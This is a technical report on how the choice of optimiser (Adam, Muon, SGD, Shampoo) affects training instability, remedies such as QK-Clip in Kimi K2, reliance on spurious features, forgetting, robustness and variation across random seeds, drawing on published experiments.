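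Adaptive optimisers have a different stability limit. Adam divides each weight's step by √V̂, so its stability depends on the curvature after the same rescaling. If V̂ stays fixed and β₁ is 0.9, the limit on this rescaled sharpness is 38/η. This is larger than the 3.8/η limit for gradient descent with momentum because Adam averages its gradients instead of adding them up. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022), Cohen and others found that the rescaled sharpness settles around 38/η when Adam is trained on full batches. But V̂ also changes during training and shortens the steps of weights with large gradients, so Adam can keep moving into regions where the ordinary sharpness is too high for gradient descent.

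Muon without momentum takes steps of a fixed size, however small the gradient is. With a single weight, it behaves like sign descent in the previous section and jumps back and forth across the minimum until the learning rate η falls. The curvature h determines how much loss remains, up to ½hη². Changing the update rule can therefore change the form of the stability condition as well as its numerical threshold.

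### Does a flat minimum generalise better?

Many researchers expect flat minima to generalise better than sharp ones. The usual argument is that the loss on new data has its minimum in a slightly different place from the training loss. If the two minima are 0.1 apart along a direction with curvature h, a model at the training minimum has a loss on new data ½h × 0.01 above the lowest value. That difference is 0.75 for a curvature of 150 and 0.06 for 12. Yu and Morozov summarise the common view that SGD with small batches finds flatter minima, while Adam frequently finds sharper ones that may generalise less well.

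Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* that sharpness depends on which weights we use to represent the same function. In the two-weight model, multiplying u by 12.25 and dividing v by 12.25, starting from (1, 1), raises the sharpness from 2 to about 150 without changing any prediction on training or new data. ReLU units allow the same rescaling, as the previous section noted. A sharp solution can therefore generalise exactly as well as a flat one, so raw sharpness cannot by itself explain why one model generalises better than another.

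One reply is to measure curvature relative to the size of each weight. If u changes by a fraction a and v by a fraction b, the loss near any minimum of the two-weight model is about ½(a + b)². Measured this way, the sharpness is 2 at every minimum, so rescaling no longer affects it. Another reply is that optimisers don't rescale networks arbitrarily, so raw sharpness could still be informative for comparing networks trained in similar ways.

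Experiments cast doubt on flatness as a general explanation for why networks generalise. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested sharpness measures that are unaffected by rescaling the weights, using image and language models. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation and was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper models did better on data from a different distribution. A developer who raises the learning rate may well get a flatter solution, but cannot infer from this that the model will be more reliable.

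### Growing attention scores under Muon

The failure in the Kimi Team's 53-billion-weight test model began in the attention heads. An attention head multiplies each token's representation x by a matrix W_q to get a query q, and by another matrix W_k to get a key k. The score of token j for token i is qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key. For each token i, the head then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to the score.

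A token that scores one point more than another gets 2.7 times as much attention. If all the scores grow a hundredfold, the gap becomes 100 points and the attention head in effect uses only one token. A small change in the weights can then switch the head abruptly from one token to another.

The size of a score is at most the product of the lengths of the two representations and the spectral norms of W_q and W_k. The network normalises the representations, so *Kimi K2* attributes the growth to the two matrices. If the norm of each grows tenfold, the scores can grow a hundredfold. Muon makes this worse, which the paper explains by the singular values of its updates. These are all equal, whereas Adam's updates usually have a few large ones. An update that is equally large in every direction may be more likely to line up with directions in which the weights are already large, and to add to them.

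The team offers this as a hypothesis. In support, it reports that an earlier 16-billion-weight model trained with Muon had more evenly spread singular values than one trained with Adam. This is consistent with the hypothesis but does not show that the alignment occurs or that it causes the growth.

Two existing remedies did not suit Kimi K2. A soft cap limits the attention scores after the head has computed them, so the underlying products of queries and keys can still grow. Normalising the queries and keys, as DeepSeek-V4 does in its own way, was not possible because Kimi K2's form of attention never computes the full keys when the model is in use.

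The team therefore added a procedure called QK-Clip, which acts on the weights:

1. Muon updates the weights as usual.
2. For each attention head, the procedure looks up S, the highest score that the head produced on the current batch.
3. If S is above a threshold τ, it computes γ = τ/S.
4. It multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √γ each, which multiplies their scores by γ.

Kimi K2 used a threshold τ of 100. If a head's score reaches 125, γ is 100/125 = 0.8, and multiplying the query and key weights each by √0.8 ≈ 0.89 brings the score back to 100. All heads share the part of the key that encodes position, so the procedure leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full γ, which avoids affecting other heads.

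The highest score in *Kimi K2* rose quickly to 100, stayed there for a while, then fell to a stable range after about 30% of the training steps. About 500 of the model's 3,904 heads (12.7%) needed clipping at least once during the first 70,000 steps, and none did after that. The team reports no loss spikes at any point in pre-training and published the unsmoothed loss for every step except those at the very beginning.

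Clipping prevents extreme scores, but it also immediately changes the function the network computes, because it scales all of a head's scores, including those far below the threshold. Suppose the head in the example gives two tokens scores of 10 and 5. Before clipping, the first token gets about 148 times the second's share of attention. Clipping reduces the scores to 8 and 4, and the ratio to about 55. Further training may restore the earlier pattern or find another way to lower the loss.

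The team checked whether clipping does harm by training two models of 3 billion weights, one with plain Muon and one with clipping at a much stricter threshold of 30. The loss curves were almost the same, and there was no statistically significant drop on downstream tasks. This is good evidence that clipping does little damage to ordinary performance at that size. It doesn't cover refusals, shifted inputs or the effects of further fine-tuning, and there is no version of Kimi K2 trained without clipping for comparison.

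This kind of growth is not a general property of Muon either. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) tracked the highest attention score in a small one-layer model with normalised attention, and concluded that score explosions could not explain why Muon was more effective on some parts of the model than on others. In *AdaMuon* (2025), AdamW produced several loss spikes in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, at a learning rate of 0.001, while Muon remained stable. Which optimiser is more stable depends on the architecture, the scale and the learning rate.

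### Spikes in DeepSeek-V4

The DeepSeek-V4 models were also unstable to train, but the problem arose in a different part of the network. Like Kimi K2, they are mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes on the models, the developers traced the spikes to extreme values in these layers, which the routing amplified.

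*DeepSeek-V4* describes two remedies. The first, Anticipatory Routing, breaks the feedback between the router and the rest of the network. The network processes each token with its current weights but chooses experts using a slightly older copy. When the system detects a loss spike, it rolls training back a short way, runs in this mode for a period and then returns to normal. The extra running time is about 20%, according to the technical notes.

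The other remedy is to clamp the values inside the experts. Each expert multiplies a linear part by a gate. Throughout the training of both models, the developers kept the linear part between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the clamp removed extreme values "without compromising performance", which is the developers' own assessment.

The clamp is part of the network's computation and limits which functions the network can represent, whereas QK-Clip edits the weights and then stops. Anticipatory Routing temporarily changes which experts receive which tokens, and therefore which experts learn from them. Both the clamp and Anticipatory Routing therefore change the training run in ways beyond removing the instability.

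### Muon's collapse in reinforcement learning

Instability can also destroy abilities a model already has. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, applied reinforcement learning to two existing language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote five or eight answers, a program marked each one right or wrong, and training scored each answer relative to the others. They trained each model with two versions of this method on two sets of problems, giving eight settings.

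Accuracy improved with AdamW, but with Muon it stayed near zero in all eight settings, often below the model's accuracy before training. Fan and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token of an example answer provides a target. Here, each answer receives a single score, and a group of answers provides no signal if all are right or all are wrong. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, about 43% of its groups of eight answers will be entirely correct and therefore provide no signal.

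Muon makes gradient noise more damaging because it equalises the singular values of each update, giving weak, noisy directions as much influence as strong, informative ones. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with AdamW and found that its gradients had a consistently lower signal-to-noise ratio in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning.

They also tested the explanation by changing the filter. Their optimiser, Pion, keeps Muon's iterations but uses coefficients that push large singular values towards 1 and small ones towards 0. One pass of its suppression step turns a singular value of 0.9 into 0.94 and one of 0.1 into 0.002. Pion trained successfully and did better than AdamW. A version with the opposite filter, which strengthened small singular values and weakened large ones, never improved on the starting model. Applying Muon to each attention head separately did not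 prevent the collapse.

These controls make the account plausible, but all the optimisers used the same learning rate, 10⁻⁶, for only 40 or 80 steps. The same rate can produce steps of very different sizes in AdamW and Muon, so the experiment doesn't show that Muon would fail at every learning rate. The failure was also specific to this kind of training. When Fan and colleagues trained a robot-control model from demonstrations, the model's success rate in simulation was 93.65% with Muon and 79.45% with AdamW.

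Other experiments found that Muon can work in reinforcement learning. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied models that act over several steps, trained with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Muon remained stable at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and ended with more successes than AdamW did at 10⁻⁶.

However, Muon's updates to the main weight matrices were then 3.53 times as large as AdamW's. When the experimenters matched the update sizes, the late gain disappeared, and in one setting a tuned AdamW came close to Muon. Muon's advantage here was that it tolerated larger steps. Together, the two papers show that knowing which optimiser a run uses is not enough to predict whether it will collapse.

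### Do spikes and their remedies leave a mark?

When the loss spikes, developers can let the run continue, go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), or go back and also skip some data. In *PaLM*, Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) describe using the last option on a Google language model with 540 billion weights. They restarted from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, and the spikes did not recur. Training on the skipped batches from a different checkpoint did not cause a spike. The trigger was the combination of particular data with particular weights, so the skipped text was not necessarily bad.

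Skipping batches changes what the model learns from, and every later update starts from different weights, so the final weights very likely differ. It remains an open question whether skipping batches changes the model's behaviour more than a different random seed would. An experimenter could branch several runs from the same checkpoint, apply the remedy in half of them, and compare the finished models at equal loss, using stress tests as well as held-out tests. The Kimi Team's small clipping test has the right form, but it measures only loss and ordinary task scores.

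There is some direct evidence that an unstable optimiser can affect the finished model. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) studied grokking, in which a small network first fits its training examples and much later begins to answer unseen ones correctly. The Muon runs reached this point early, then repeatedly lost accuracy on unseen examples. Across five seeds, each Muon run fell below the accuracy threshold at 137 to 321 later evaluations, and accuracy dropped as low as 16.27%. The AdamW runs fell below the threshold once or twice in four of the five seeds.

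A developer who stopped one of these Muon runs during a collapse would keep a much worse model. The comparison somewhat favours AdamW, because the experimenters chose AdamW settings that had been stable in a preliminary search but found no stable settings for Muon. AdamW also collapsed when its learning rate was high. At 0.01, 918 evaluations fell below the threshold, while none did at 0.001. The networks were small and the tasks artificial, so we can infer little from the result about how often language models collapse this way.

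For large models, the measurements mainly show that the remedies keep the scores below the cap and stop the loss from jumping, without lowering benchmark scores. A smooth loss curve cannot show that the model is otherwise the same as one from an undisturbed run, though developers often assume it is. The loss is a single average over the training data, and different functions can have the same loss, as the two linear networks in the previous section did.

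## Does the optimiser change robustness and generalisation in experiments?

Pascanu and colleagues argue that an optimiser affects the kind of solution a network finds, as well as how quickly it finds one. The architecture fixes which functions a network can represent, but training reaches only some of them, and the optimiser helps determine which. They want researchers to design optimisers that favour solutions with useful properties, even if training takes longer.

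Sparsity is one of their two examples. In a sparse network most weights are close to zero, so an engineer can delete them without reducing accuracy much. A method called Powerpropagation encourages sparsity by replacing each weight with a power of another number. Pascanu and colleagues point out that multiplying each weight's gradient by |w|^β, with β above 0, has an equivalent effect. If β is 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights tend to stay small unless reducing the loss requires them to grow. Training is slower and needs more careful tuning.

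This example also raises the objection that there is no special reason to use the optimiser if rewriting the weights can do the same job. They reply that both approaches are worth exploring, and that someone who fine-tunes an existing model can choose a new optimiser but usually cannot change the architecture. Another objection is that models should learn good solutions from data, not from biases that engineers build in. They answer that every optimiser already has such biases, whether or not anyone chose them. This is also true when a laboratory switches to Muon only for speed.

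### Forgetting earlier tasks

A network that learns a second task often loses the ability to do the first, because the new updates overwrite weights that the first task relied on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Pascanu and colleagues compared how much networks forget when trained with SGD, Adam or AdamW, and Shampoo, an older optimiser related to Muon.

For each weight matrix with gradient G, Shampoo keeps a running sum L of GGᵀ and a running sum R of GᵀG, and steps along L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4). If the sums contain only the current gradient, with singular value decomposition G = USVᵀ, then L^(−1/4) and R^(−1/4) each divide every singular value s of G by √s. This leaves UVᵀ, which is Muon's step without momentum. In practice the sums include many past gradients, so the two optimisers behave differently.

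SGD and Adam estimate the effect of changing each weight as if the others were fixed. When several weights could each correct the same error, all of them change, so the network overcorrects and later updates have to reverse part of the change. Pascanu and colleagues suspect that these unnecessary changes spread what the network learns over more of its capacity than the task needs. Shampoo accounts for some of the interaction between weights, so it should leave more capacity free for the next task.

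In their first test, small networks with one hidden layer learned three versions of the MNIST handwritten digits in turn, each with its pixels shuffled differently. They tuned each optimiser separately and gave all three optimisers the same initial weights in each of ten trials. Shampoo gave the highest final accuracy, averaged over the three tasks. Pascanu and colleagues stopped training on each task based on test error, so they attribute Shampoo's advantage to less forgetting rather than better learning of any single task. This stopping rule makes the models roughly comparable but does not equalise their losses.

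In the other test, the network trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) on the digits 0 and 1, then for one epoch on 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it ended with high accuracy only on the last pair. With Shampoo, it also forgot, but it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not fix the problem, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that Adam's steps were too large. However, the test compared the optimisers after equal training time, not at equal loss, so Adam may have forgotten more because it fitted each new pair more closely.

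A network of this kind with 100 hidden units has about 80,000 weights, and Kimi K2 has about 13 million times as many. The tests show that the optimiser can affect forgetting, but they give no estimate of the effect in a language model fine-tuned in several stages.

### A pixel that gives away the label

In the digit experiment from the start of the report, the bright pixel is a spurious feature, a pattern that predicts the label in training but not when the network is in use. A network can classify the training images perfectly from the digit's shape, from the pixel, or from both. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers for ten epochs, and chose the best learning rate for each optimiser.

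With SGD, Adam and Muon, accuracy on images without the pixel rose and later fell as each network came to rely on the pixel. The network trained with SGD had the highest peak on these images and relied on the digit's shape for longer.

More training would probably not have closed the gap between SGD and Muon. When Dragutinović and colleagues extended training to 100 epochs, SGD's accuracy levelled off on images whose pixel indicated the wrong digit. They also trained a simple classifier on the values in each network's last hidden layer, and it recovered both the digit and the pixel perfectly. Both networks had therefore learned both features but weighted them differently in the output.

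Dragutinović and colleagues compared whole training curves and peak accuracies in this experiment, not models at equal loss. SGD's higher peak is also hard to use in practice, because an ordinary held-out test set would contain the pixel too, and a developer could not use accuracy on it to decide when to stop training. To find the peak, the developer would need to suspect the pixel already and have images without it.

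The ranking depended on the pixel's brightness. SGD did best at the default intensity of 1, but at about 3.5 it fell behind the other two. Beyond that point, SGD's accuracy on images without the pixel dropped steeply, while Muon's hardly changed. When only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel, all three optimisers reached almost perfect peak accuracy on images without it. They still differed on images with a misleading pixel, where SGD again did better with dim pixels and worse with bright ones.

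The deep linear network discussed earlier suggests why. Suppose the digit's shape is a component of strength 4, and the pixel is a component of strength 1 when dim and 8 when bright. Using the same equations and starting strength as before, we can calculate how much of each component the network has learned when the stronger one is 99% complete:

| Pixel | Digit learned, gradient flow | Pixel learned, gradient flow | Digit learned, spectral descent | Pixel learned, spectral descent |
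|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim (strength 1) | 3.96 | 0.02 | 3.96 | 1.00 |
| Bright (strength 8) | 0.73 | 7.92 | 4.00 | 7.92 |

Gradient flow's order of learning is ideal when the digit is the stronger component and damaging when the pixel is stronger. Under spectral descent, making the pixel brighter barely changes the digit's share. The linear network is only an analogy for the image classifier, because it must learn both components to reach zero loss, whereas the classifier needs only one.

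### Adam and SGD on stronger spurious features

Adam's peak in the pixel experiment was lower than SGD's. Vasudeva and colleagues, however, found that networks trained with Adam relied less on spurious features than networks trained with SGD. Their main results are:

| Task | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch | Accuracy after swapping the patch colours | 66.6% | 86% |
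| Digit above a photograph | Accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit above a photograph | The same, after retraining the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Artificial yes/no inputs | Test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

In the first task, images of the digit 0 had a red patch in the corner, and images of 1 and 2 had a green one. The network trained with SGD gave the same label as a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the network trained with Adam. This fits the paper's theory, in which gradient descent produces a straight boundary and sign descent produces a bent one.

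The second task combined a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half of each image with a car or a truck in the bottom half. The vehicle always determined the label, while the digit matched the label in 95% of the training images. The worst group consists of images where the digit doesn't match the label. The SGD network classified only 0.8% of these correctly, which means it followed the digit almost every time. The Adam network did far better, at 14.2%, but still got about six in seven wrong.

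Retraining only the last layer on data with balanced groups raised the SGD network's score from 0.8% to 71.0%, so the network had already learned a good deal about the vehicles but made little use of it. In this case, someone who knew about the problem would gain much more by retraining that layer than by switching to Adam, and would gain most by doing both.

The last row comes from a three-layer network with 50 inputs, each +1 or −1. A complicated rule on eight of the inputs always gave the label, and one other input was a simple but imperfect clue to it. Vasudeva and colleagues evaluated both networks at the lowest training loss that both optimisers had reached, so a better fit to the training data does not explain the gap of about eight percentage points. They also compared the optimisers at similar training loss on their artificial clusters, where the gap was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage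 points. The size of the effect evidently depends heavily on the task.

The experiments also used four standard benchmarks. In one, the model must identify waterbirds in photos, and most waterbirds appear against water. In another, it must identify toxic online comments, and toxicity correlates with mentions of particular demographic groups. Adam improved accuracy on the worst-performing group in all four and raised average accuracy slightly. These tasks are closer to real use, though the models are still small classifiers rather than generative language models.

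These results could differ from the pixel experiment's because of how easy the spurious feature is to learn. SGD first learns a coloured patch or a clear black-and-white digit because it is easier to learn than the feature that matters, whereas the dim pixel is harder to learn than the digit's shape, so SGD learns the shape first. Dragutinović and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain the results of *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2026), in which colour predicted the digit in 99% of training images. All the optimisers eventually learned the task, and Muon learned it fastest.

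This explanation risks being circular if the evidence that a feature is stronger is that SGD learned it first. Dragutinović and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by varying the brightness directly, but they can only suppose which feature was stronger in the other studies. A stricter test would measure how quickly a network learns each feature on its own and use that to predict the ranking of the optimisers before training on both features together.

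Vasudeva and colleagues cite work by Ma and others (2023) in which Adam could be either more or less robust than gradient descent, depending on whether noise added to the data affected coarse patterns or fine detail.

### Shared rules and separate memories

The cleanest comparison at equal loss is the routing task from the theory section, in which only the SGD network handled unseen combinations of source and destination.

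The shared hidden layer is a 64 × 64 matrix, large enough to hold a separate solution for each combination. After training with SGD, its rank (the number of independent directions it uses) was about 4, which is enough for a task about four numbers. Spectral descent produced a much higher rank, which Dragutinović and colleagues interpret as a sign of memorisation.

They then looked for the same contrast in a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with two attention layers of two heads each. It learned to predict the next number in sequences that move round a cycle of eight numbers in fixed skips. If the numbers run in order from 1 to 8, a skip of 3 leads from 1 to 4, then 7, then 2. They trained the network on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and tested whether it could also handle −2.

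After 40,000 steps, the network trained with SGD handled the new skip, but the one trained with Muon did not. The same happened with three or four heads per layer, and with −1 as the missing skip. Dragutinović and colleagues suspect that Muon develops all the heads at once, so that related skips end up in different heads and the network never learns the rule they share. Neither stronger weight decay nor introducing the skips gradually helped Muon.

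However, SGD's advantage depended on a narrow set of conditions. It disappeared when they:

- replaced the squared loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models
- added layer normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers
- added the feed-forward layers that normally follow attention
- reduced the size of each head.

Language models normally have the first three of these features. Adam and AdamW also appeared to fail on the new skip, even in the original set-up. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that replacing AdamW with Muon would remove an ability that AdamW provided.

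### Rare facts

Learning everything at once helps when some of what matters is rare. Suppose one matrix has to store two facts, one making up 90% of the training examples and the other 10%. Each fact pairs an input direction with an output direction. With a squared loss and weights that start at zero, SGD's first step weights each fact by its frequency, so it strengthens the common fact nine times as much as the rare one. Muon's first step strengthens both equally.

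Adam's first step depends on how the network represents the facts. If each fact has its own input and its own output, the gradient has the rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.1). Adam's first step keeps only the signs, which makes the two nonzero entries equal, so it matches Muon's step. If the common fact instead uses the direction (1, 1) for both input and output and the rare fact uses (1, −1), each scaled to length 1, the rows become (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). All the signs are positive, as in the worked step at the start of the report, so Adam strengthens the common fact and leaves the rare one unchanged. Later steps can correct this, but Adam isn't guaranteed to strengthen both facts equally.

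*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* tested the idea on language models that answered questions about people's biographies. Some people appeared in the training data much more often than others. Muon did better than Adam, and most of its benefit came from the feed-forward layers and from the attention matrices that determine what information a head passes on, rather than which tokens it attends to.

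If two models have equal average loss, the one with lower loss on rare examples must have higher loss on others. Models with the same pre-training loss could therefore know different things. A model that learns rare items more readily could also learn rare errors in the data, which would be harmful. The biography task does not measure this, but the routing task is a reminder that memorising each case well is different from finding the general rule.

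### Corrupted images and misspelt text

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach the most favourable conclusion about Muon in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, using larger models than most of the experiments above. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 (11 million weights) and the transformer ViT-S (22 million), on the ImageNet photograph collection. They trained two language models, with 124 million and 354 million weights, on web text. They tuned the learning rate and schedule separately for each optimiser and repeated the runs with three seeds.

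The robustness tests for the image models used 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The tests for the language models used text with characters inserted, deleted, swapped or mistyped. Muon had the best average score for all four models. It was also best on every family of corruption for ViT-S and every kind of typing error for the language models. For ResNet-18, SGD was slightly ahead of Muon on blur and on digital corruptions such as compression. Adam beat SGD on the transformer but lost to it on ResNet-18, so their ranking depended on the architecture even within a single study.

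Ruan and colleagues also measured the margin, which is how far the correct answer's score is above the highest score for a wrong answer. To get these scores, they trained a small probe for each layer to predict the answer from the layer's values. At the last layer of ViT-S, the average margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. A larger margin means that corruption has to shift the scores further before the answer changes. But doubling all the scores would double the margin without changing any answers, so the 5% difference between Muon and Adam is modest evidence.

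More importantly, Ruan and colleagues gave each optimiser the same amount of training and did not match the models' losses. A model that is better on clean text will usually be better on misspelt text too. Suppose one model has a loss of 3.30 on clean text and 4.30 on misspelt text, and another has 3.25 and 4.25. The second has the lower loss on misspelt text, but misspellings raise both models' loss by 1.00. Comparing models with equal loss on clean text would rule out better performance on clean text as the explanation.

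Their theory does make that comparison, for a one-layer classifier whose classes fall into groups (dog breeds, for example, would form one group). Each class has one input feature that it shares with its whole group and one that is unique to it. They prove that when the training loss first falls to any given level, Muon's average margin is larger than that of a simplified Adam. It is also larger than gradient descent's, except at extremely low losses. This supports the experiments, but every feature in the model reliably indicates the class, so the theorem does not cover a case like the bright pixel, where one feature is misleading.

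These results are compatible with the pixel experiment. Corruption removes some of an image's information, and a network that uses many features can fall back on the ones that survive. Such a network is also more likely to have learned to use a misleading pixel, which adds false information. The larger language model in this study is still about 3,000 times smaller than Kimi K2, and deployed models have also been fine-tuned, which could strengthen or remove such differences.

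### Conflicting readings of effective rank

To explain why Muon's features might be more useful, Ruan and colleagues measured how many directions a layer's values occupy. They took the singular values σᵢ of the matrix of hidden values, calculated the shares qᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ², and defined

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one share is 97% and the other three are 1% each, the effective rank is 1.18. Averaged over layers, the smaller language model had an effective rank of 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. For ViT-S, the figures were 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam.

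Ruan and colleagues take a high effective rank as a sign of rich features that will be useful for other tasks, but in the routing task a high rank went with memorisation. Pascanu and colleagues found that their Shampoo networks had a lower effective rank than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and they give this as the reason the Shampoo networks forgot less. Muon is closely related to Shampoo, yet it raised the effective rank compared with Adam.

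Differences between the experiments may explain part of this. The routing result concerns the rank of a weight matrix, while the other two concern the values inside the network. The tasks also differ in how much there is to learn: ImageNet has a thousand classes and plenty of structure, while the routing task has one rule and needs only four directions. A solution that uses many directions may suit ImageNet but be wasteful for the routing task.

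Even in the study by Ruan and colleagues, effective rank is a poor guide to behaviour. Their SGD-trained ViT-S had almost twice the effective rank of the Adam-trained one, but the Adam-trained model's features transferred better to new tasks. Measuring effective rank therefore can't replace testing how a new optimiser affects behaviour.

### From pre-training to later tasks

Before Muon was introduced, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Hong Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed that models with equal pre-training loss can have different abilities. The experiments used simplified artificial languages for which a model can reach the lowest possible loss. Continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling, using a larger model, or changing the training algorithm produced models that all had this loss but performed differently on later tasks. Among these models, flatter solutions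 tended to do better, although later experiments, discussed in the previous section, have cast doubt on flatness as a general guide.

Later experiments used natural data and the optimisers that developers now use, but with less control over the loss. Ruan and colleagues froze their image models and trained only a new final layer for each of four tasks: satellite images, food, flowers and cars. Muon's features matched or beat those from Adam and SGD in all eight combinations of model and task. They also fine-tuned all the weights of their language models on three collections of instructions and answers, and the models pre-trained with Muon predicted the answers better. As in the corruption tests, the models had equal training budgets but not equal losses, so some of Muon's advantage may come from better pre-training.

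All the language models were fine-tuned with Adam, including those pre-trained with Muon. This isolates the effect of the pre-training optimiser. The results show that a model can keep an advantage from Muon after a switch to Adam, but they do not show whether Muon would also have been better for fine-tuning.

*Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), by Jingyuan Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot AI, compares every combination of AdamW and Muon for pre-training and fine-tuning. Using Muon for both stages gave the best results. When a model had been pre-trained with AdamW, fine-tuning it with Muon gave no significant advantage over fine-tuning it with AdamW. A developer who uses Muon only to fine-tune a model that someone else pre-trained with AdamW should therefore not expect the gains reported for Muon in pre-training. The comparisons measured ordinary skills such as coding and mathematics,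 so they do not show whether changing optimisers between stages affects how well safety training holds.

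## How large is the effect beside chance, tuning and data?

To judge a difference between two optimisers, we need to know how much two runs with the same optimiser differ when only the seed changes. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equal held-out scores but different behaviour elsewhere. They distinguish this from a fault in the data, such as the ink marks that doctors sometimes draw around skin lesions they think are cancerous. A classifier that uses the ink scores better on held-out photographs, so well-trained models will tend to use it whatever their seed or optimiser. In an underspecified task, the candidate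 solutions have equal held-out scores, and an arbitrary choice determines which one the developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues count the seed, the initialisation scheme and the learning-rate schedule among such choices.

### Fifty classifiers that differ only in seed

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" tested 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with only the seed changed. It also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on a separate collection of 300 million images, after fine-tuning each copy with different random choices. Every copy was stress-tested on ImageNet pictures corrupted at the highest severity and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings.

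| Test | ResNet-50, mean accuracy | ResNet-50, standard deviation (points) | BiT, mean accuracy | BiT, standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

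If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the ResNet-50 copies score between 75.8% and 76.0% on held-out images and between 17.3% and 22.1% on pixelated ones. Pixelation is the extreme case, with a spread 24 times as large as on held-out images. The ratio is about three for brightness and about two for ObjectNet.

Held-out accuracy also poorly predicted which copies would do well on corrupted images. The correlations were weak, and all their confidence intervals included zero. Copies with similar average accuracy can also give different answers. The ResNet-50 copies had almost the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but two copies typically disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 16% of ordinary held-out images. Many of the ObjectNet disagreements must be between two wrong answers, since the copies were right only about a quarter of the time.

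D'Amour and colleagues repeated the exercise with two medical systems, training ten copies of each with different random weights at the start of fine-tuning. One system detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' scores varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from training than on the standard test. There were only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard test, and scores on small samples vary more by chance, but the difference was still statistically significant after allowing for this (p = 0.007). The copies also differed in calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on every familiar camera but clearly different calibration on the new one.

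The other system classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy on two of the four skin types tested varied more between copies than its overall accuracy did. Sampling noise could easily explain this for one type, but less easily for the other (p = 0.03). One result at that level among four skin types is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

### Seeds in language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Within each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers were less so. Agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If a question has four equally popular answers, chance gives 25% agreement and a κ of 0.5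 adds half of the remaining 75%, so two seeds would agree on 62.5% of such questions and disagree on 37.5%.

Two of the runs with 410 million weights had unusual accuracy for their size, and they were also the only runs with loss spikes. The spikes may have affected the finished models, but two runs are not enough to show that they caused the difference.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, examined the probabilities that five seeds of each of these models gave to every possible next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

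KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose two models each give the correct token a probability of 0.6. One gives two wrong tokens 0.3 and 0.1, and the other gives the same tokens 0.1 and 0.3. Both models have a loss of 0.51 on this token, but the divergence between them is 0.22. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it doesn't measure how the models differ on the wrong ones.

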